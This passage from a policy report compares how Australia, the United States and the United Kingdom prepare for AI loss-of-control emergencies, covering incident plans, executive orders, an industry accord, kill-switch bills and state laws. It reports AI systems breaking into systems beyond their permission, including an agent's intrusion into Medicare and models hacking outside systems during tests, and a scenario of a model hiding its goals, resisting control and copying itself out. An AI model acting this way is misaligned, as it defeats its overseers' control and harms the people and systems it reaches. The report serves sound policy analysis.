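Grundy and Sadler want the framework to list AI explicitly as a hazard and give it its own plan, and they point out that China already lists AI security in its national emergency plan. An Australian plan would set out who can authorise each response, such as restricting access to a model, rolling back a service or asking a computing provider to isolate a system. It would also cover the side effects of switching off AI that essential services depend on.

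Much of the work would be introducing AI developers, data centre operators and safety researchers to Australia's emergency managers, since they mostly do not know them. Mengesha and colleagues also advise this. The plan would need working lines of communication with foreign governments, especially the US government, because most of the relevant models and companies are overseas. The proposal also includes exercises and a review of Australia's critical infrastructure law, which does not treat frontier AI computing as a distinct source of risk.

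The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* reports that Australian experts have assessed five AI threats to their country. One is an AI laboratory losing control of a model because the model copies itself, improves itself or gets past containment.

A separate plan may not be needed. A model that spreads to other computers will often have to break into them, which is a cyber incident under the existing definition. Every new plan also takes staff to maintain and rehearse, and officials can lose more time deciding which plan applies when there are more of them.

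In June 2026 an autonomous OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare system, according to The News International's *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (2026). The incident tested the existing arrangements, and it should have been an easy case for the framework because unauthorised access fits the cyber definition well.

PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government's processes were well designed for malicious attacks but not for recognising and handling a novel incident. Because officials were unsure how novel the incident was, the government did not consider the wider policy and strategic questions early on. The incident was labelled correctly, but the label did not bring in the right people, which is much the harm that Grundy and Sadler describe. A better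 plan alone would not have fixed everything, because OpenAI's first disclosure was also inadequate in its timing and method.

PM&C concluded that AI will change the likelihood and severity of many kinds of hazard, and that every agency leading a response must reassess its risks and plans. Updating each agency's plans, rather than writing a separate one for AI, suits an AI-assisted disease outbreak, where health officials should lead anyway. But it doesn't settle who would lead if an AI system itself were the emergency, and the argument for a dedicated plan is still strong in that case.

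The review also comes much closer than the safety chapter to naming loss of control. Its executive summary warns that advancing AI systems will probably continue to behave in ways that are "difficult to predict, monitor and control", and that more incidents are likely. Australia's cyber security centre has issued a public alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, about AI that does not behave as its users or developers intend. This is an unusual subject for routine official advice, although the alert covers risks to organisations rather than to humanity.

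The Australian government has promised new powers over AI incidents but does not have them yet. It accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November 2026, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports. One recommendation is to consider requiring AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and other safety incidents within a fixed time, but accepting it did not create a duty to report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the governing Labor Party plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". If Parliament passes these plans into law, Australia will have legal powers over AI incidents even though its AI strategy never mentioned catastrophe.

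### Why countries without frontier developers give the risk little space

National AI strategies give little attention to existential risk partly because they are meant to promote the use of AI. Canada wants 60% of its businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%, and its government believes that people will not use AI unless they trust it. A ministry trying to win over hesitant businesses has an obvious reason not to mention human extinction. Some experts also expect AI's effects to be modest. Farida Akhtar, a finance lecturer at Macquarie University, told Scimex (2025) that AI would probably bring targeted efficiency gains rather than sudden change across the economy, and that the Australian plan's emphasis on growth matched this.

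Poorer countries have more pressing problems. Iluobe and Selvan cite the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who said that Africa should not even talk about AI while people lack electricity. On this view, safety can wait until governments have met basic needs. Existing institutions are also better suited to familiar harms. A deepfake victim, who may well be a politician, can complain to a regulator, but nobody can file a complaint about a gradual concentration of power.

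African governments also have little influence over AI development. African developers produce less than 0.5% of the world's machine learning and large language models, and only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. These governments cannot inspect an unreleased model in California or order its developer to stop, so they might reasonably have their few specialists work on problems they can affect.

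An existential catastrophe would by definition affect countries without frontier AI companies too, whoever built the system. In the Medicare intrusion, a government without such companies had to deal with a foreign developer's failure on a small scale. Such a government may even need a response plan more than the United States does, because it will probably hear about the danger later and has less influence over the developer.

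Iluobe and Selvan also reject the idea that safety can wait for development. Many of the harms have already reached Africa, and others are building up as governments make commitments to foreign infrastructure and standards that will be hard to reverse. They argue that the choice between innovation and safety is largely artificial, and cite research on how large technology companies influence which issues governments prioritize.

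This reply is persuasive about the cheap parts of preparation, such as deciding which ministry would take the call from a foreign AI company, because a lack of money does not justify leaving them undone. The reply is weaker on prevention, since having a great deal at stake does not give a country any influence. Even if Zambia spent its entire AI budget on reducing existential risk, the companies training the most powerful models would probably not change their plans.

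Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet recommends encouraging frontier AI companies to do research, training and safety work in the country, so that the government has more leverage over them. That could work, because a company with staff and computers in Australia has more to lose by ignoring a government order, though the government would also have more to lose by giving one.

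## What has the United States planned for?

The United States already has the influence over AI companies that Australia hopes to gain, because most companies training frontier models are American. Since January 2025 the federal government has used that influence mainly to ask companies to cooperate. Its plans cover in some detail people who use AI for hacking or making weapons, but say much less about AI systems that people can no longer stop. Several bills in Congress would cover loss of control, but none has passed. The most specific laws on loss of control so far are state laws in California and New York.

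### From the 2023 order to the AI Action Plan

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. The order's definition of a potentially dangerous model included "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception, as well as help with weapons and cyberattacks. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders without a vote in Congress, so a later president could also cancel the orders Trump has signed since.

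Trump's strategy is the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in it. The phrase "AI safety" does not appear in the plan, according to the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*. Earlier in 2025, the administration had also dropped the word "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The plan still covers several severe risks under other headings.

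The passage most relevant to existential risk in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon make cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons more dangerous. Its examples do not include loss of control. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate frontier models together with their developers and that agencies recruit leading AI researchers. The plan treats the risks in American models as "a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

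A section on research comes closer, acknowledging that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, run a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems because, it says, unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. That motive may not matter much, since a method for controlling military AI could also help a company control a frontier model.

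The plan recommends that CAISI work with industry to include AI in the standards and equipment of emergency response teams. The government's cybersecurity playbooks would require officials to consult AI specialists, and a new centre would share threat information among operators of critical infrastructure. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, welcomed these measures as part of a "nervous system" for detecting AI threats. They would help in the first hours of many emergencies, but the plan's section on incident response is about limiting damage to services when AI systems fail. It does not put anyone in charge of responding to an escaped model or give anyone the power to stop one.

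Biosecurity is the part of the plan most relevant to extinction. The plan recommends requiring institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and enforcing this rather than relying on voluntary attestation. The Wilson Center found no public sign by August 2026 of a government-wide replacement for the 2024 screening rules that included such enforcement, or of the system the plan recommends for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Some of this work may be secret, but DNA suppliers would have to know about rules that bind them.

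The Wilson Center counted seven recommendations with a completed public output, 54 partly implemented, nine in progress and 33 that could not be verified from public information. Model evaluation had moved faster than most other areas. CAISI has published evaluations of two Chinese models and, with its British counterpart, a preliminary assessment of a third model's hacking abilities. The public record does not show whether any agency has acted on the results.

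Some experts think this kind of flexible approach suits the uncertainty. In a November report, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) listed loss of control among the risks that demand serious federal attention, but recommended focusing on officials' awareness and a quick response. A quick response still requires someone with the authority to respond, and the plan gives no one that authority.

### A test for hacking ability

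Trump had intended to sign a more ambitious order on May 21, 2026, but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On June 2 he signed a reduced version, Executive Order 14409. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mostly concerns the security of government computers. For frontier models it sets up the following process:

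1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberspace, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. Those become "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that defenders can use the model to find and fix weaknesses early.

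The developer can decline at every stage. The order also rules out using this process to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies face no penalties for staying out, though doing so might make it harder to win government contracts.

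The benchmark partly measures dangerous abilities, the first of the three conditions for loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe, because a system that escapes will often need to break into other computers. It doesn't measure the second condition, whether the model tends to use its abilities against its developers' wishes, so a model that constantly deceived its overseers but was a mediocre hacker would fall below the threshold.

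The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order continues a shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattack. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short. Another gap is that access begins at most 30 days before a release to partners, when a company may already have been using the model internally for months.

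### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until August 1 to finish the benchmark and the terms of access. On August 4 the White House presented a framework to leading AI companies, which agreed to it, but the administration does not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the contents, based on accounts from people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, though it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch. The framework does not appear to cover open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

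Under one reported term, developers would hold the model in a high-security environment during the review and limit their own employees' access. This could matter for loss of control because it would briefly restrict internal use, which earlier proposals often overlooked. However, the restriction would come late, and a company could avoid it by not submitting the model.

The secrecy drew complaints from opposite sides of the regulation debate. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Nolan the framework was a "de facto licensing regime". In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because developers could train a model to pass a published test. Hiding which dangers the review covers is much harder to justify, because Congress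 and the public cannot tell whether it includes tests for deception or resistance to shutdown.

The government can also act without anyone's consent. In June 2026, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models after the company's partners reported ways around the models' safeguards, according to the Wilson Center. This shows officials can find a legal tool quickly when they want one. But export controls are poorly suited to loss of control, because they only restrict who may use a model, and the company can keep running it for everyone else.

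### The "Super Intelligence" accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The new term covers both spam filters and hypothetical systems that outperform every human expert, so a federal document about "super intelligence" is no evidence that anyone in government has planned for the latter.

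The accord of the same day has more substance. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed it, as did OpenAI's president and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
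- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

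The first layer goes further than the June order by covering training as well as release, and what a model does on its own as well as what people do with it. The clause on unintended hacking came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. A company that kept all four promises would be more likely to notice if it was losing control of a model.

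The government would not necessarily hear about it, because these terms require reporting only within the company, up to the board. They also don't require anyone to stop training, whatever the tests show. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to a series of safety failures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", whereas Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, JD Vance, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The administration promotes the same restraint abroad through its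 Carolina Principles.

Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to put the accord into practice. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the group will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers, AI companies and others.

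This makes two leaders loosely responsible for the accord, but neither one's ordinary job includes handling AI emergencies. The intelligence director coordinates the spy agencies. The FTC protects consumers and competition, and it can act against companies that deceive the public. It might be able to punish a firm that falsely advertised having the accord's controls, though probably long after the failure.

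Clayton may also let the AI industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers already have such a body, FINRA. It can fine members or expel them from the business, because federal law requires most brokers to belong and a government regulator supervises it. Without a similar law, an AI body could do little to a company that left.

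### Hacking or loss of control?

The table compares the administration's main steps by the kind of danger they address. The August framework's entries rest on press reports.

| Step | Misuse by people | AI acting on its own | Can companies refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Cyberattacks and weapons | Research on control, response to failures | Yes, for model evaluations |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Cyberattacks | Nothing specific | Yes |
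| Review framework, August 2026 | National security risks | Unknown | Yes |
| Accord, September 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Alignment, unintended hacking | Yes |

The cyber measures provide some preparation for loss of control, because an escaped model has fewer systems it can break into if hospitals, banks and power companies have fixed the flaws in their software. The June order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate these repairs, but in August officials reduced it to a system for sorting reports and passing them to an existing platform, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

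But a model could also spread without breaking into any system, by renting computers with stolen money or persuading an employee to copy it. Fixing software flaws also does nothing about a gradual loss of human influence, which none of the four steps addresses. The Congressional Research Service notes that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "steerable, and controllable". That requirement covers the government's own systems, not the frontier models that companies are still developing.

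### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

Congress has enacted one measure specifically about AI more advanced than any that exists. Section 1535 of the annual defence act, which became law in December 2025, required the secretary of defence to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee, and its members include the second-ranking officers of most of the armed services, so it is senior enough to change what the Pentagon does.

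Its duties, set out in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), include:

- forecasting which technologies could lead to artificial general intelligence, over several time horizons
- writing a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing such systems, and for reducing their risks
- working out how commanders would keep oversight of military AI, and whether humans could override it
- assessing how adversaries might develop and use advanced AI, and preparing defences

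The requirement to look across several time horizons avoids the main weakness of Britain's risk register. The question about overriding AI also concerns loss of control, but of weapons and command systems the Pentagon itself would use. The law does not cover what the armed forces should do if a private company loses control of a model. That case is probably more urgent for existential risk, since companies are building the most capable systems.

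The committee must meet at least once every three months and deliver a report to Congress by January 31, 2027, with a public unclassified part. If the Pentagon met the April deadline, the committee should have met at least twice by now. There is no obvious public sign that it has met or even exists. Senior officers don't usually announce their meetings, so this is only weak evidence that the committee is inactive. The report will be a better test. The committee's legal mandate ends on December 31, 2027, which leaves eleven months to act on the report.

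Staffing is a more concrete reason for doubt. The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies (cited in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). An office this short-staffed would struggle to carry out a new policy on artificial general intelligence as well.

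The administration's main AI documents hardly mention the risk that humans lose control of AI, but lack of concern among officials is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Dozens of current and former officials put the chance of this happening at 10% or more in a survey described in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Nearly half of all respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. Worried officials may have been more likely to answer, so the survey shows that the worry exists inside the government but not what the typical official thinks.

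### Bills that Congress has not passed

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) would give the federal government the power it most obviously lacks. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House after AI agents hacked outside systems, but it has not become law. It would apply to companies that offer AI systems to others through an online service, if the systems took more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Those companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off users and shut it down completely.

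The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of four events would count:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
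- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario"

Only the second event requires harm, so officials could act while a disaster was still avoidable, as Gomez and colleagues recommend. The loss-of-control definition may be too broad. Today's models often pursue slightly wrong goals, and a literal reading could count a coding assistant deleting the wrong file as an incident. The bill reduces this problem by requiring a response in proportion to the danger.

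The bill has more serious gaps. Events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count as incidents, yet the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face began in a cybersecurity evaluation. The bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, so a court might decide that the exemption ends once a model gets out. Congress could clarify this by adding one sentence. Another gap is that the secretary's orders would go to the company responsible for the system. That works for a model on the company's own computers, but it may not help with a copy on someone else's cloud account, and the cloud provider may have too little AI revenue for the law to cover it. The law would not apply to an AI laboratory with no product on sale.

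Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. In the Friday-night example of an escaped model, managers could wait two weeks before reporting it. Shutdown orders could be much faster. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to court within 60 days, but the order would stay in force during an appeal to the secretary. This is close to acting first and reviewing soon afterwards, which suits a fast emergency.

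A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. How well these fines deter a company depends on its revenue. A company at the bill's revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its models and could not survive the larger fine for long. A company earning $73 billion a year takes in $200 million a day, and might choose to pay the fine if it thought that stopping would let a rival take the lead.

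Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, also not enacted, would turn the June order's voluntary access into a mandatory NSA review with penalties, Faegre Drinker reports. That would close the order's largest gap, though whether it helped with loss of control would depend on what the NSA tested for. The FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to report a loss of control even if it had not caused harm, would put a civilian agency in charge of oversight instead. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan told Nolan that AI governance should be "where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA knows more about hacking and can handle secrets, while a civilian agency could publish its reasoning and work more easily with outside scientists.

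The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). It too is only a bill. It aims more directly than the other proposals to prevent an existential catastrophe instead of responding to one. As Reason's title suggests, critics think its definitions would cover systems already in use. Any such ban is hard to draft because lawmakers have to prohibit something nobody has built, using traits that researchers can measure beforehand.

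### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the most important American law in force on catastrophic AI risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

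That last item puts loss of control into American law, though the threshold for harm is far below extinction. The gap in scale matters less than it might, because a company looking for ways its model could escape and kill 51 people would also find many of the ways it could kill more. A gradual loss of human influence would not count, because it involves no single incident.

Large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish a framework for managing these risks. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This requirement is unusual and valuable, since an unreleased model may be a company's most dangerous one. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people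 are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only after someone has been hurt. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is small for a company of that size.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text, including its definition of catastrophic risk, close to California's. The act takes effect in January 2027, requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, and creates an AI office in the state's financial regulator.

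| | AI Kill Switch Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill, not enacted | In force | In force from January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reports | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to order a shutdown | Yes | No | No |
| Highest penalty | $20 million a day | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Neither California nor New York can order a company to stop a dangerous model. A state regulator that received an alarming report would have to pass it to the federal government, where nobody has clear power to act on it either. The state laws also may not last. In January 2026 the Department of Justice created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, the Wilson Center reports. In March the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state AI laws. A federal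 standard would make sense for a danger that crosses borders, but if it overrode the state laws without imposing equivalent duties, it would remove reporting that the federal government does not itself require.

### What the November elections may change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Those alone could help, since committees could ask the Pentagon whether its steering committee has met, or demand to see the August framework.

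New laws are less certain. All the bills above lapse when the old Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judges strong AI legislation much more likely than before, but Trump would still have to sign it, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto. A kill switch has a better chance than a ban on superintelligence, because it has a Republican sponsor and leaves companies free to keep building. A U.S. House discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* uses the term "catastrophic risks", so the idea has also reached lawmakers who want a single national standard.

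### The six tests

The United States partly meets the first two tests, mostly through work that preceded its current AI policy. RAND's 2024 assessment under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act considered whether AI could disempower humanity. Neither the June 2026 order nor the reported terms of the accord mention that possibility. The assessment is now old for such a fast-moving technology, but the Pentagon's January report could update part of it.

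No US official or agency is clearly responsible for existential risk from AI. The Super Intelligence Force comes closest, but its task is to carry out an accord based on self-policing. The NSA director decides which models have dangerous hacking abilities, the homeland security secretary would issue shutdown orders if the Kill Switch Act passed, and CAISI tests models. In a loss-of-control emergency, each could reasonably expect another to lead.

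Legal powers are the test the United States fails most clearly. The federal government could reach more frontier developers than any other government, but it has no law designed for ordering one of them to halt a dangerous model. The Anthropic case suggests that officials would improvise. They might succeed, but they would be arguing about the law during the hours when the model was easiest to stop.

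Funding is partial. The Congressional Research Service found that the June order relies on money agencies already have, and that the Treasury did not specifically request any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Neither the June order nor section 1535 requires an exercise to rehearse a response. The 2022 Act requires one for catastrophes in general, and the government could use a runaway AI system as the scenario.

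## What have the United Kingdom and the European Union put in place?

The British government has written more openly than the US government about losing control of AI, and it employs specialists to test for the danger. But British ministers have few powers designed for the emergencies their scientists describe. The European Union has gone further in law by imposing binding duties on the companies that build frontier models, though these duties leave open what the EU itself would do in an emergency.

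### Britain's strategies since 2021

In September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, the UK's *National AI Strategy* stated that the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system that pursues goals people did not intend. Few strategies written to promote growth have included a similar statement. The government's commitments on this risk were modest. The Office for AI, a small policy unit, was to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks across government, which included finding out how much technical expertise officials had. The government also promised to monitor AI progress more closely.

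The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the government, does not repeat the sentence. Most of its 50 recommendations concern computing power, data, skills and getting people to use AI. On safety, it mainly recommends continued support for the AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

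Britain's work on existential risk had moved to other government offices, so comparing only the two strategies would wrongly suggest that the government was no longer concerned. In 2023 the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, consulted more than 50 experts. It concluded that the evidence was too thin to rule out an existential threat from badly controlled AI, though many experts thought one highly unlikely. This conclusion is more careful than the statement in the 2021 strategy, but it appeared in a research paper, which does not bind ministers.

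### What the state could do in a crisis

Britain's general plan for emergencies is the Resilience Action Plan, which the Cabinet Office published in July 2025. Its most useful part for AI is the National Capabilities Assessment, which, unlike the risk register, tests how well the government could respond to an emergency, whatever the cause. The assessment is close to what Kristen MacAskill suggested to the House of Lords inquiry.

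The plan's 2026 implementation report describes the latest round of assessment. According to Mengesha and colleagues' summary, the Cabinet Office assessed all 23 of the country's response capabilities with support from GO-Science, and for the first time had a red team (people assigned to look for weaknesses) challenge the results.

This is a good method for a danger whose probability nobody can agree on, but officials can only find gaps in the capabilities they think to examine. A general review might establish whether hospitals could cope with a long power cut, but it would not reveal whether anyone could trace a copied AI model across rented computers unless the reviewers had a scenario that required it. Mengesha and colleagues identify this gap: the assessment has no set of AI scenarios behind it, and no body is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require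 across departments. That should be fairly easy to fix, because GO-Science already supports the assessment and writes the government's AI scenarios.

### Five versions of 2030

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures for officials to test their policies against. The office produced its first set in 2023. It chose five major uncertainties and imagined two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five most varied and informative. For the new edition, GO-Science worked with the AI Security Institute and the science department, split one uncertainty in two and rewrote every scenario.

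Each world has scores from 1 to 5. The security score reflects both whether AI systems stay under human control and how much harm malicious users do.

| World | Capability | Security | What happens to human control by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | Agents sometimes surprise their operators, for example by deleting emails |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | Operators occasionally lose control of systems, which gather resources and evade shutdown |
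| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Systems generally act as intended, and people stay involved in most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | Systems generally act as intended, but people overrule them less and less |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | The leading system hides its goals and controls critical systems |

Two of the five scenarios include an outright loss of control. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. During training, the leading system picked up a goal of resisting human control, and its developers dismiss the warning signs because they are in an arms race. A leaked memo suggests that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server, but its deception makes incidents look isolated and repairs look successful. Looking ahead to 2040, GO-Science writes that such systems might use cyberattacks or dangerous science to keep or gain power, and that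 in the most extreme case this "could pose an existential threat".

Open Frontier is arguably the more useful of the two for emergency planners. In it, AI progress has slowed and skilled people are still better at strategy and open-ended work, but some systems escape their operators' control. Someone who doesn't believe superintelligence is possible could still accept this scenario as a reason to plan. Transformation Economy includes the gradual route, in which systems follow instructions but people hand over more and more decisions. GO-Science expects people in this scenario to become "increasingly disempowered" even if the technology stays secure.

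One of the document's main findings is that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" if governments do not intervene. No government has published a clearer statement of the risk, and the chief scientific adviser wrote the foreword. However, the cover is marked "This is not a statement of policy", and the scenarios deliberately leave out anything the British government might do, so they cannot show whether the government has a plan for the Take-Off scenario.

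GO-Science declined to estimate how likely each scenario is. That is reasonable for an exercise meant to broaden people's thinking, but officials cannot put the scenarios straight into the risk register, which requires a likelihood. The timing would fit, since a hostile system in charge of critical infrastructure by 2030 falls within the register's five-year period for accidents.

Mengesha and colleagues object that the scenarios describe worlds but not what a government would need to do in them. They compared their own library of AI crises with the five worlds and judged that each crisis could happen in at least two of them. If so, the government can plan for these crises without assuming that Take-Off will happen, though most of them fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn.

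### Testing a model and stopping it

The AI Security Institute is the strongest part of Britain's preparations. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI. They test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, which gives ministers a source of information besides the AI companies. The testing is itself risky. During one of the institute's tests in July 2026, a model attacked a real software project, the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

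The institute is not a regulator, and companies give it access by agreement. If it found, two days before a model's release, that the model could evade its safeguards and copy itself, it could warn the company and the minister. The company could still release the model, and the minister would have to find an existing law that allowed the government to intervene. Companies have good reasons to cooperate, since the institute finds faults they would want to fix and a public dispute with it would be embarrassing. Those reasons are weakest, and warnings matter most, when a company is racing a rival.

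The government has also started to prepare a response. In February 2026 it could not name a mechanism for coordinating preparedness for loss of control. On October 12, Narayan told Parliament that ministers must prepare for serious incidents in which AI systems "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". The government would set up a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, strengthen its own cyber defences with frontier AI, and consider changing a cyber security bill already before Parliament.

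The Cabinet Office, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were among the bodies that issued the press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The joint release is encouraging because Britain had kept its emergency planners and AI specialists in different departments. But it does not show that the team it announces is on duty yet, and the team will also need legal powers to compel companies and data centres to comply with its requests.

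### The shutdown clause

Some MPs had already tried to provide those means. The text of their proposal, New Clause 12, is in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the official record of the Commons debate on June 16. The campaign group ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked on the clause with the Labour MP Alex Sobel and that more than ten MPs from several parties supported it.

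The clause would have allowed regulations giving the secretary of state "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems running in one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- something had compromised the security or operation of an important network or information system
- an AI system that a data centre used or deployed had caused this or contributed to it
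- the result was a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life

Data centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. They could have reopened only after reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent another. The minister would have had to explain each order to Parliament within seven days. Few proposals combine legal power, rehearsal and limits on abuse.

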